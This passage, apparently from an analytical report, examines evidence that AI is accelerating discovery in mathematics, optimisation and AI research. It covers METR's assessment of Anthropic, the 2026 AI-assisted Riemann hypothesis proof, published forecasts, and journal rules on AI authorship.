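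It is hard to detect a change in the rate of discovery from a short list of problems. Mathematicians solved 13 of Green's problems between 2019 and 2025, or just under two a year. They solved three more between January and mid-August 2026, when the old rate would have produced about 1.15. If solutions arrive at random, there is about an 11% chance of three or more in that period even with no acceleration, so the increase may be real but could also be chance.

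The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a public database of the Erdős problems, well over a thousand questions left by Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996. Bloom warns against using it to measure the speed of discovery, because it records when he changed a problem's status, and the solution may be decades older. If an AI search in 2026 turns up a forgotten solution from the 1980s, the status changes in 2026 and the old result looks like new progress.

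Cunningham and Rush therefore dated each solution by the year of the paper that Bloom cites. This places the solution from the forgotten paper in the 1980s. But yearly dates are too coarse to locate a breakpoint in January 2026, and a recent solution may have no paper yet. Their series rises in 2024, well before their breakpoint, and again in 2026, with a burst of solutions credited to AI. They have no good explanation for the 2024 rise and treat the whole series as very weak evidence.

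A problem can also be marked "open" after it has been solved. In *Star Fleet Math*, Snyder lists 27 Erdős problems for which one AI system has proposed solutions, and cautions that many problems marked "open" already have informal or partial answers online.

#### Mathematics since August

The evidence from the sparse lists changed within weeks. In mid-August, the Poincaré conjecture was the only solved Millennium problem. In September OpenAI's agents proved the Clay Institute's statements on Navier–Stokes, in October OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof settled half of another problem, and on 20 November Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis with internal Claude models (djbinder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*).

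One solution in 26 years had become three in less than four months. At the old rate, the chance of two or more solutions in the 16 weeks after mid-August was about 1 in 14,000. A single solution is a poor basis for estimating a rate, but even if the true rate had been five times as high, the chance would have been only about 1 in 600. The Millennium list was far too short to reveal a modest acceleration, but this one was large enough to detect.

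It is weaker evidence about the rest of mathematics, because OpenAI had set agents to work on every open Millennium problem and would hardly have made the same effort for an obscure lemma. The lists also overlap. The Riemann hypothesis is on Hilbert's, Smale's and the Clay Institute's, so adding up the lists would count a proof of it three times.

AI was also solving less famous problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), AI's first historically significant proof came in May, when an OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's conjecture about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. Bloom had listed this problem among the ten most important Erdős problems a month earlier. Within days, mathematicians used related techniques to solve other problems. OpenAI announced ten more results on 1 August, three of them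 solutions to Erdős problems, and its October release contained hundreds of papers. djbinder counts dozens of open problems solved in recent months by AI or by people with heavy AI help.

Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator" because companies don't publish the problems their models tried and failed to solve. They took 68 of the 652 Erdős problems still open in August, chosen for interest and difficulty, and gave five AI systems $300 to spend on each. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other systems solved none.

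That score is compatible with the successes elsewhere, because the problems were hard and still unsolved in August, and $300 buys a tiny fraction of the effort that OpenAI put into Navier–Stokes. The benchmark is mainly useful for comparing models over time. If researchers run each new model on the same 68 problems with the same budget, the change in the score will not depend on which successes a company chooses to announce.

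#### Records in optimisation

Cunningham and Rush tracked seven measures of progress in optimisation. Stockfish, a chess program, has gained about 50 points a year on the Elo scale of playing strength since 2013. Its developers have credited a language model with one change, which made it 0.6% faster. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, became 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% faster in its four yearly releases from 2022 to 2025. Since 1990, mathematicians have barely improved the theoretical limit on how fast computers can multiply large matrices.

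In two speed contests, AI has set records without clearly changing the trend. In one, people compete to train a small language model, nanoGPT, to a fixed standard as fast as possible. AI has made five of the recorded improvements, which account for a fairly small share of the total. In a similar image-recognition contest, a company's AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23%, which is not unusually large for that contest.

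Cunningham and Rush found this puzzling, because in January other researchers had used a simple model, at trivial cost, to beat the best known result on all five optimisation problems they tried.

Some of the missing progress may be happening inside companies. Google DeepMind disclosed in 2025 that its AlphaEvolve system had sped up one of the calculations used to train its Gemini models by 23%. OpenAI says that work managed by GPT-5.6 Sol made its models generate text more than 15% more efficiently. Neither improvement would appear in any of the seven series, and companies have no obligation to announce such improvements.

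### Why some fields moved and others did not

Cunningham and Rush offer four possible explanations for the differences between fields, and more than one could be true. One is that people may have spent more on AI in some fields. Anthropic, for example, promised up to $100 million of free use of its Mythos Preview model for finding and fixing software flaws. Events in mathematics since August fit this explanation well, because some of the hardest problems were solved soon after companies put thousands of agents on them.

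AI may also compare better with people on some kinds of problem than on others. Companies train their models more heavily for some tasks, and tasks are easier to train on when success can be checked quickly and cheaply. This unevenness would be harder to change with money.

The other two explanations are that discoverers may disclose results in some fields but keep them secret in others, and that some fields may have better data. A series that misses many discoveries will look flatter than it should, so if either explanation is right, optimisation could have sped up as much as vulnerability research without anyone outside the companies noticing. METR tested the secrecy explanation a few weeks later, when Anthropic let it look at internal data.

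### Research speed inside Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside look so far at how much AI speeds up a company's own research. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work.

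METR saw scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that METR dated each model from the day most employees could use it. Dating models by public release would have left out those that never came out, which may already have been helping to build their successors.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or 3 times. Well-specified tasks have answers that a computer or a person can readily grade, and METR is unsure how far the gains extend to open-ended work. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning the limit to well-specified tasks.

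The public part of the evidence is that AI models' benchmark scores have been rising faster. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that this score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, its estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

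Adding models from other companies brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR gives two possible reasons: Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the old trend look too slow and the recent one too fast, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Models also increasingly score close to the maximum on Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes further progress hard to measure.

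METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the overall pace is 1.9 times the old one, that guess implies Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times without AI. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a number.

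#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment, and METR could disclose the removals. METR reports that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress, other intermediate measures and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic did so because it thought the information could help other developers move faster. Readers can therefore examine the benchmark trend, but they have to trust METR about much of the rest, including its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI.

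Anthropic had been more cautious in public, saying in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to be meaningful, but Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling of progress due to AI as a warning threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early warning threshold by 15 July, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

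The assessment gives some support to the secrecy explanation for the flat optimisation series, because progress inside Anthropic sped up while the public records showed no clear change. But Anthropic is only one company, and a benchmark index measures how capable the models are, not how many new algorithms its researchers found.

### Scientists who use AI

Outside computer science and mathematics, researchers have mostly compared scientists who use AI with those who don't. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to recognise AI-assisted research from titles and abstracts. In the version *Nature* accepted, they applied it to 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology, and it classified 310,957 of them (0.75%) as using AI.

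Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers, received 4.84 times more citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier than those who did not. But AI papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than other papers. The researchers measured this by placing papers in a mathematical space where those on similar subjects lie close together, then calculating how wide an area a sample covered. The scientists who cited AI papers also engaged with one another 22% less. AI use was concentrated in topics with plentiful data, and a topic's popularity or funding made little difference.

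The productivity figures do not isolate AI's effect on a scientist's output, because people who adopt new methods early may already be more ambitious, better funded or in larger laboratories. Hao and colleagues found that AI users' advantage remained when they compared scientists with similar early careers, but scientists can differ in ways that an early publication record doesn't reveal.

The way researchers identify AI users can also create a publication gap by itself. Suppose a scientist counts as a user after one AI paper, and every paper has the same 0.75% chance of being an AI paper. Someone with 2 papers has a 1.5% chance of counting as a user, and someone with 20 papers has a 14% chance. Users would have published far more than other scientists on average even if AI had no effect on anyone.

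Even a real gain for each user might not add up to a gain for science. If AI papers win citations that other papers would have received, users benefit but the total stays the same. The narrowing is likewise a comparison between AI papers and other papers. Since AI papers were fewer than one in a hundred, they could cluster tightly without much reducing the range of topics scientists study overall.

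Most of the data also predate AI that writes proofs or runs experiments. The most common methods were statistical tools such as support vector machines, which sort data into categories, though language models had also become one of the more common methods. Hao and colleagues found similar patterns for recent generative AI but call that analysis preliminary.

### Experiments as a limit on the total

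Suppose a research project's time is split evenly between thinking and experiments. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster but the experiments take as long as before, the project takes 55% as long, so it goes only 1.8 times faster. Even infinitely fast thinking would only double the project's speed. Similarly, AlphaEvolve made one calculation in Gemini's training 23% faster, but this cut total training time by only 1%, so that calculation must have taken up about 5% of the training time.

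Better thinking can replace some experiments, because a researcher with more time to think can choose more promising experiments, make them smaller, or analyse old ones more carefully. Economists often describe such trade-offs with a Cobb–Douglas function, in which output keeps rising as one input grows, but by less and less. The table compares both assumptions when AI makes thinking ten times faster.

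| Share of the work that is experiment | Thinking cannot replace experiments | Thinking can partly replace experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 times faster | 7.9 times faster |
| 50% | 1.8 times faster | 3.2 times faster |
| 90% | 1.1 times faster | 1.3 times faster |

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) applies the second assumption to Anthropic. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. A model's capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. Since compute has not grown faster than before, algorithms must have improved more than twice as fast to double the overall rate of progress, and Cotra estimates about 2 to 3 times. If researchers' labour and the computing power for experiments matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so labour must have become 4 to 9 times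 more productive. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10 times because the easiest improvements are found first, so each new one takes more work.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra notes how closely this matches, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. People who feel faster may be counting work they would not have bothered to do without AI.

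*Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (Kwa, 2026) addresses the same question using Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. If coding had taken half of their time, and every piece of code needed a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding could only have doubled the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore rules out the strictest form of the bottleneck if the extra code is useful. It may not be, because researchers might be testing many more ideas in code while finding good ones no more often than before. Others at METR also dispute Kwa's assumptions.

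METR's evidence on this is mixed. One Anthropic researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and now try far more ideas. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot judge how thorough it was.

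AI researchers can run thousands of experiments at once on computers, but a clinical trial has to recruit patients, and a neutrino detector built in ice requires drilling. Experiments make up much more of the work in fields like the last two, so the work as a whole should speed up less under either assumption. AI could still raise the number of discoveries per year without making any one of them arrive sooner. If it halved the failure rate of drug candidates in trials from 90% to 45%, the same number of trials would produce more than five times as many drugs, but each drug would take as long to develop as before.

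The fields with good data on discovery are mostly those where results are easy to check. A computer can verify a proof in Lean, measure how fast a program runs or confirm that a flaw crashes it. Biologists and chemists usually judge one another's work by its quality, which no single number captures. Public data will therefore tend to show the largest acceleration that AI has produced in any science. Any acceleration in medicine will appear much later, because a new drug may need a decade of clinical trials.

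## Published forecasts and how they have fared

Most published forecasts about AI and major discoveries mention the Nobel Prize, but they predict different events, so dates that seem to conflict may be compatible.

### A prize and a prize-worthy discovery

Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts into one. By June 2026, 70 people had answered its question *When will an AI win a Nobel prize for the first time?* (2022), and their median date was June 2039. They put a 25% chance on a prize by late November 2029, a 25% chance on one after 2081 and a 13.6% chance on one after 2199.

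In September 2025, traders on Manifold, a play-money betting site, gave AI an 86% chance of making a major scientific discovery by 2030. The discovery has to be worthy of a Nobel Prize but doesn't have to win one.

Both forecasts can be reasonable. If an AI makes the discovery in 2029 and a prize follows in 2039, the Manifold traders will have been right and the Metaculus median will match the year of the prize. A ten-year wait would be short by recent Nobel standards. The Metaculus question's title also requires the AI itself to win, and the Nobel statutes make that unlikely, which may be why forecasters give about a one-in-seven chance to the year 2200 or later.

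The early end of the Metaculus forecast is harder to defend. Only four rounds of prizes remained between June 2026 and late November 2029, and a committee would have to award a prize to an AI itself in one of them. Some forecasters may have assumed that a prize to people for an AI's discovery would count.

The Manifold figure has a different weakness because it depends partly on the judgment of the market's creator. The market's description rules out "some obscure theorem" but doesn't define Nobel-worthy work, and traders asked the creator whether AlphaFold already qualified. AlphaFold's developers won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, but the market was still open 11 months later, so the creator had apparently not accepted it. Traders therefore had to estimate both the chance that AI would make such a discovery and the chance that the creator would accept it. A price of about 86% could mean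 that they put these at 95% and 90%, or that they were certain of the discovery and 86% sure the creator would accept it.

### What named people predicted

Individual forecasters differ as much in what they are predicting as in their dates.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Date | Must the AI work alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroaki Kitano, 2021 | AI makes a stream of discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize or better | 2050 | Yes, very largely |
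| Ross King, 2025 | AI becomes good enough to win Nobel Prizes | 10 or 50 years | Yes, under the Nobel Turing Challenge |
| Sam Rodriques, 2025 | AI makes a Nobel-worthy discovery | 2030 at the latest | Not specified |
| Dario Amodei, 2024 | AI is smarter than a Nobel winner in most relevant fields | As early as 2026 | No discovery needed |
| Jack Clark, 2025 | AI matches or exceeds the intellectual abilities of Nobel winners | Late 2026 or early 2027 | No discovery needed |
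| Jack Clark, May 2026 | People make a Nobel-worthy discovery with AI | Within 12 months | No |
| Gary Marcus, 2025 | AI does not conceive and carry out Nobel-calibre work | The next few years | Yes |

Semafor's *AI may soon make Nobel-level discovery, scientists predict* (2025) repeats King's estimate and explains that the AI would have to oversee the whole project, from hypothesis to data analysis. Clark, who co-founded Anthropic with Amodei, set a much lower bar in May 2026, which a future laureate might meet by using AI for one important step. Clark's forecast ends in May 2027, long before a Nobel committee is likely to consider the work, so someone else will have to decide whether it came true.

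In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, called the predictions by Amodei and Clark absurd. He expected AI to be valuable to future laureates but highly doubted that it would do Nobel-calibre work on its own. Clark's 2026 forecast and Marcus's could therefore both come true.

Marcus compared the new predictions to Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. Nine years later, Marcus knew of no radiologist whom AI had replaced. That doesn't settle whether Hinton was right, because a program can read scans better than a radiologist without taking the radiologist's job.

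Marcus's reasons for his forecast have held up poorly. He argued that Nobel-calibre science needs sound logic and originality, which AI lacked, and pointed to its failures on river-crossing puzzles. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that in September 2024 Marcus also accused an OpenAI employee of "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day solve the Riemann hypothesis. The condition that the AI must work alone has held up better than the rest of the forecast.

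### Expert panels

The non-profit Forecasting Research Institute surveys 339 experts from industry, universities and policy every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. The panel also gave estimates for 2027 and 2030, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The forecast covers augmentation as well as automation, since substantial assistance from AI would count.

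The past record of solved conjectures gives a rough check on the 60%. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* collected well-known conjectures from Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians settled them. The time to a proof fitted an exponential curve with a half-life of about 100 years, so each conjecture had about a 0.7% chance of being solved in any year, however old it was. The sample has biases, since people may remember a conjecture because it was hard. Still, at that rate mathematicians would have solved about 1.2 of the seven Millennium problems in the 25 years after 2000, and they solved one.

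At the same rate, the chance of somebody solving at least one of the other six within 15 years is

1 − exp(−6 × 15 × 0.0069) ≈ 46%

The rate would have to be about one and a half times as high to reach 60%, even if AI took part in every solution. The median expert's forecast is therefore consistent with a fairly modest acceleration.

In 2025, the State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, made the stricter prediction that "open-ended agents make a meaningful scientific discovery end-to-end". Its *Can AI Agents Make Scientific Discoveries?* explains that the agents must drive the work from hypothesis to paper. People may set the broad domain and provide laboratory access but not the central idea. The best evidence would be independent reproduction or acceptance by a serious scientific venue.

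The State of AI Report grades its own predictions. It marked a 2023 prediction about self-improving agents as a miss. It counted as a hit a 2024 prediction that a major machine-learning conference or workshop would accept a paper by an AI scientist. Including workshops made the 2024 prediction easier to meet, since they generally accept papers more readily than the main conferences do. The report also says a workshop paper does not prove a meaningful discovery.

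The grade for the 2025 prediction was due in the October 2026 edition. Under the published criteria, a strict grader would have struggled to find a qualifying result by then. OpenAI's staff had chosen the Navier–Stokes problem for their agents, and the State of AI Report had already classed results with a "human-chosen question" as falling just short. Claude's enzyme system came closer to an open-ended search, but nobody knew what the enzymes did. A more generous grader could treat a list of Millennium problems as a broad domain.

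### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which control how the prime numbers are spread out. If it is true, the number of primes up to x never differs from a standard estimate by much more than √x × log x. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof on 20 November 2026, after working with an unreleased Claude model. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which concerns a larger family of functions.

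The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it the next day, after four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same result. Two independent tools confirmed that he had proved exactly Mathlib's statement. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted every step.

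#### Who did what

The argument descends from one by the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov, who gave a new proof of a counterpart of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's method bounds the number of points on a curve by constructing a function that is zero at each of them many times over. If the function has at most D zeros in total, and is zero m times at each of N points, then

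N ≤ D/m

so a higher multiplicity m gives a better bound. Multiplicity comes from derivatives, and whole numbers have nothing that corresponds to a derivative in any obvious way.

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of how the two got around this. Alpöge was combining two ideas, one of them new, that worked in a simplified setting, and guided Claude to a comparable situation for the real problem. There they tried chaining theta lifts, which carry highly symmetrical functions from one setting to another, so that each link would imitate multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X links. Alpöge gave this as one example of tens of such contributions and wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

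His timeline starts on 6 October with a result OpenAI announced and ends on 16 November, so the final push, after months of collaboration, took about six weeks and drew on a rival company's work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts this long, expert-guided effort with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt.

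By this account, Alpöge chose the problem and the line of attack, and Claude supplied many of the decisive steps. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude and has a reason to give it generous credit, so outsiders would need the log to estimate how much each contributed. But his account also includes a good deal of human direction, which a company wanting to advertise Claude as autonomous would have preferred to leave out.

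A human proof may have been on the way. Hours after Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in it. If Masullo can repair the draft, AI will have brought the result forward by perhaps a few years, and if not, possibly by decades.

#### A proof without a paper

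Alpöge published no explanation in ordinary mathematical language. He first said the written version was more than 250,000 pages long. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this was a joke and that the real figure was about 60,000. Alpöge expects most of those pages to turn out to be unnecessary.

On 4 December, the Clay Mathematics Institute called the announcement a moment of "enormous historic significance". Its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) also described the road to a rigorous human understanding as arduous, and said the institute's rules rest on correctness and on "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding". According to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute's two-year wait starts only when a refereed outlet or its equivalent has published the solution. There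 is no paper yet, so the wait has not begun.

### Keeping score

Metaculus' *Will the creators of any iteration of AlphaFold win a Nobel Prize* is the easiest forecast to score, because it had a deadline of 2030 and a committee settled it in 2024. The question resolved yes with forecasters at 99%, but that figure shows little foresight if it dates from after the news. Their baseline score was only 11.2, which is what a constant forecast of 54% would get on a scale where a constant 50% scores zero and constant certainty in the right answer scores 100. Early resolution may also have lowered the score. Before the award, a trader on the Manifold discovery market wrote that AlphaFold's chance of a Nobel was trading at 30–70%, which suggests that many people found the question difficult.

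It is also a forecast about credit. AlphaFold's discovery was already public, so forecasters were predicting the committee's speed and taste.

The published forecast closest in subject to the Riemann proof is Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), which covers all the Millennium problems. In February 2025, its 14 forecasters gave a median date of December 2033 and a 39% chance of a date before 2030. By November 2025, it had 20 forecasters and the median was June 2035.

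The Riemann proof does not resolve this question. The AI must have been "operating independently", and a peer-reviewed mathematics journal must have published the proof. Alpöge chose the approach, so the Riemann proof would fail the first condition even if a journal published it next year. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes agents had more independence, but OpenAI staff steered the search, and that proof would also need to be published in a journal. Nobody can yet say that the median of December 2033 was wrong, but anyone who read it as the date when AI would first help to settle a Millennium problem would have expected that about seven years too late.

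Forecasts without those conditions are easier to judge. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) gives the estimates of Terence Tao and of superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) whom the Forecasting Research Institute had consulted. The mid-2025 Metaculus median for the Riemann hypothesis appears beside a question by casens (2021), *When will the Twin Prime Conjecture be resolved?* Traders in Manifold's *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* bet play money on who would prove the hypothesis as well as when.

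| Forecaster | Event | When forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| casens, Metaculus users | Riemann hypothesis settled | Mid-2025 | Median April 2044 |
| Metaculus users | Any further Millennium problem solved | November 2025 | Median September 2031 |
| Manifold traders | Riemann proof by people and AI together | February 2026 | 20% |
| Terence Tao | AI-assisted Riemann proof | About October 2026 | 2050 |
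| Metaculus users | Riemann hypothesis settled | Days before the proof | Median 2035 |
| Superforecasters | A further Millennium problem solved by the end of 2026 | 2026 | 10% |

Every forecast in the table was too cautious, but most concern the same event, so the six errors mostly reflect one large surprise. Mowshowitz also points out that some Metaculus users probably hadn't updated old answers.

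The Brier score measures a forecast's error as the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so a perfect score is 0. If certification in Lean counts as solving the problem, the superforecasters' 10% forecast scores 0.9² = 0.81. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. One bad score is weak evidence against a forecaster, since events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

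Forecasters had expected AI to speed up progress greatly. At the historical half-life of 100 years, the median date for a proof would have been about 2125. The median forecast was 2044 in mid-2025, which implied progress about five times as fast, and 2035 just before the proof, which implied progress about twelve times as fast. The proof still came far sooner than forecast. There was also little public sign in the mathematics that a proof was near. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier, and as far as anyone outside the company could tell, that was correct.

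The Manifold traders came closest to predicting the human role. They gave a 75% chance of no proof and a 25% chance of a proof, with about four fifths of that 25% on a collaboration between people and AI and about an eighth on an AI alone. Their market also requires publication in a prestigious journal, so it could resolve as "no proof" if a proof exists but no such journal publishes it in time.

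Forecasters may now overcorrect. Mowshowitz quotes the software engineer and writer Patrick McKenzie on a real-money market about P versus NP, another Millennium problem. The problem is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. Traders had put the chance of a resolution before 2028 at 5%, but about a week after the Riemann proof they put it above 50%. Mowshowitz considers that an overreaction, though he thinks 5% was too low.

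### How to write a question that people can settle

#### Separate dates

A forecasting question needs separate dates for discovery, confirmation and credit. Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* handles the first two well. OpenAI must make its proof public before 2027, but the market can stay open past the deadline if experts are still checking it, so a slow review doesn't turn a yes into a no. Traders gave it 3% in April 2026, and Anthropic's mathematician proved the hypothesis first.

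A forecast that a result will be confirmed should name the test, because tests take different amounts of time. Lean's checkers accepted the Riemann proof in a day, while a journal may need years. The forecast should also specify what is being confirmed, because a formal proof and a written one may differ. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result did not correspond to the written proof. In that case, a Lean check would confirm the theorem but not the written proof.

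#### A named panel of judges

There is no test for whether a discovery is "Nobel-worthy", so someone has to judge it. If the judge is the person who wrote the question, forecasters have to predict that one person's opinion, as in the AlphaFold argument on Manifold. A better question would specify in advance a panel of perhaps seven specialists with no financial stake in an AI company, a voting rule, a date for the vote and a way to replace members who drop out.

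Forecasters must then be clear about whether their number is a probability or an expected share of the panel. The Forecasting Research Institute had to revise its first report on the expert panel because of an error about a question whose answer depended on other people's judgements, according to the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. If forecasters are fairly sure that 30% of a panel will call a result a major discovery, and a majority decides, the chance that the panel will call it one is close to zero, not 30%.

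#### A threshold for AI's share

Percentages make poor thresholds because reasonable ways of dividing credit for a discovery give different answers. Listing what people may do is easier. A low threshold could require the panel to find that AI supplied at least one idea essential to the result. A high threshold could allow people to choose the problem, provide equipment and check the answer, but not suggest an approach.

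Applied to the Riemann hypothesis in early December 2026, such a set of questions would give these answers.

| Question | Condition | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | The complete proof is public | Yes, 20 November 2026 |
| Formal confirmation | Independent checkers accept a proof of the agreed statement | Yes, 21 November 2026 |
| Expert acceptance | A refereed journal publishes a proof that people can follow | Not yet |
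| Credit | A major prize honours the proof | Not yet |
| AI essential | The panel finds that AI supplied an essential idea | Probably yes |
| AI independent | People chose the problem but not the approach | No |

The Metaculus question on the Millennium problems combines three of these conditions, so a forecaster who expects an early proof but slow journal publication cannot express that. With separate questions, the gap between the first and fourth dates would also directly measure the recognition lag.

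The rules should also specify who may take part. Alpöge's timeline ends four days before the release, and he had discussed the timing with Anthropic's leadership. During those days, anyone who knew about the proof could have bet on it with near certainty while the Metaculus median was still 2035.

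## Authorship and disclosure rules for AI

Most journals do not allow AI to be listed as an author, so a panel deciding whether AI supplied the essential idea behind a result cannot rely on the paper's author list. Publishers adopted this rule in early 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release, when AI mostly helped people write, and they now also apply it to AI that finds proofs.

### The rules in force

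The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct and good practice, stated in February 2023 that AI tools cannot be listed as authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. They also cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licences, because they are not legal entities. Authors who use AI to write text, make images, or collect and analyse data must disclose which tool they used and how, and they remain responsible for everything it produced. The American Mathematical Society has adopted COPE's statement for its own journals, according to its *Use of Artificial Intelligence*.

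Medical journals mostly follow the recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added guidance on chatbots in May 2023. To qualify as an author, a person must contribute substantially to the research, help to write or revise the paper, approve the final version, and agree to be accountable for getting questions about any part of the work resolved. The committee excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for the work's accuracy, integrity and originality. It asks authors to describe their use of AI in both the cover letter and the paper.

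*Nature* and its sister journals announced in January 2023 that they would not accept a language model as an author. *Science* went further and banned AI-written text, but that November it began allowing such text with disclosure. The preprint server arXiv, under a policy also adopted in January 2023, tells authors to report significant use of AI and not to list AI as an author. Everyone who signs a paper there takes full responsibility for all of its contents, however they were produced.

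The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many of the leading computer science journals, has some of the strictest authorship criteria. The mathematician Michael Harris reproduces them in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*. Each author must be an identifiable human being, must have made a substantial intellectual contribution, and must take full responsibility for the whole paper. The ACM does not accept a group or an organisation as an author.

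Most of these rules leave it unclear whether an author who writes nothing about AI used none or ignored the rule. *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (De Bie, 2026) reports that Springer told the editorial board of a journal on which De Bie serves that it plans to remove this ambiguity by making AI statements obligatory for all new submissions by the end of 2026.

### Who signs the papers

In May 2026, OpenAI released its model's disproof of Erdős's conjecture about repeated distances in the plane. The technical paper listed "OpenAI" as its only author. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the blog Computational Complexity that this was because the result was an achievement of the whole company, and it would be wrong to single out the few people who prompted the model and checked the proof (Lance Fortnow, *Authorship in the AI Age*, 2026).

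Fortnow agreed and compared the paper to the one that reported the Higgs boson, whose author line reads "ATLAS Collaboration". But that paper names nearly 3,000 people at the end, and Fortnow thought OpenAI should do the same if it sought publication. A commenter soon added that Anthropic had released its own disproof, with Claude as the author.

OpenAI defended its practice on 1 August in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, arguing that attribution should reflect how a result was produced, so putting people's names on a proof generated entirely by AI would be misleading. OpenAI's staff helped prepare the manuscripts and formalise the proofs, and took responsibility for correctness.

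Scientists outside the AI companies usually list only themselves as authors. Scientific American describes two papers, posted to arXiv on the same day, that prove the same result in quantum cryptography. One was by Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student, and the other by the professors Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai. Both papers credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas.

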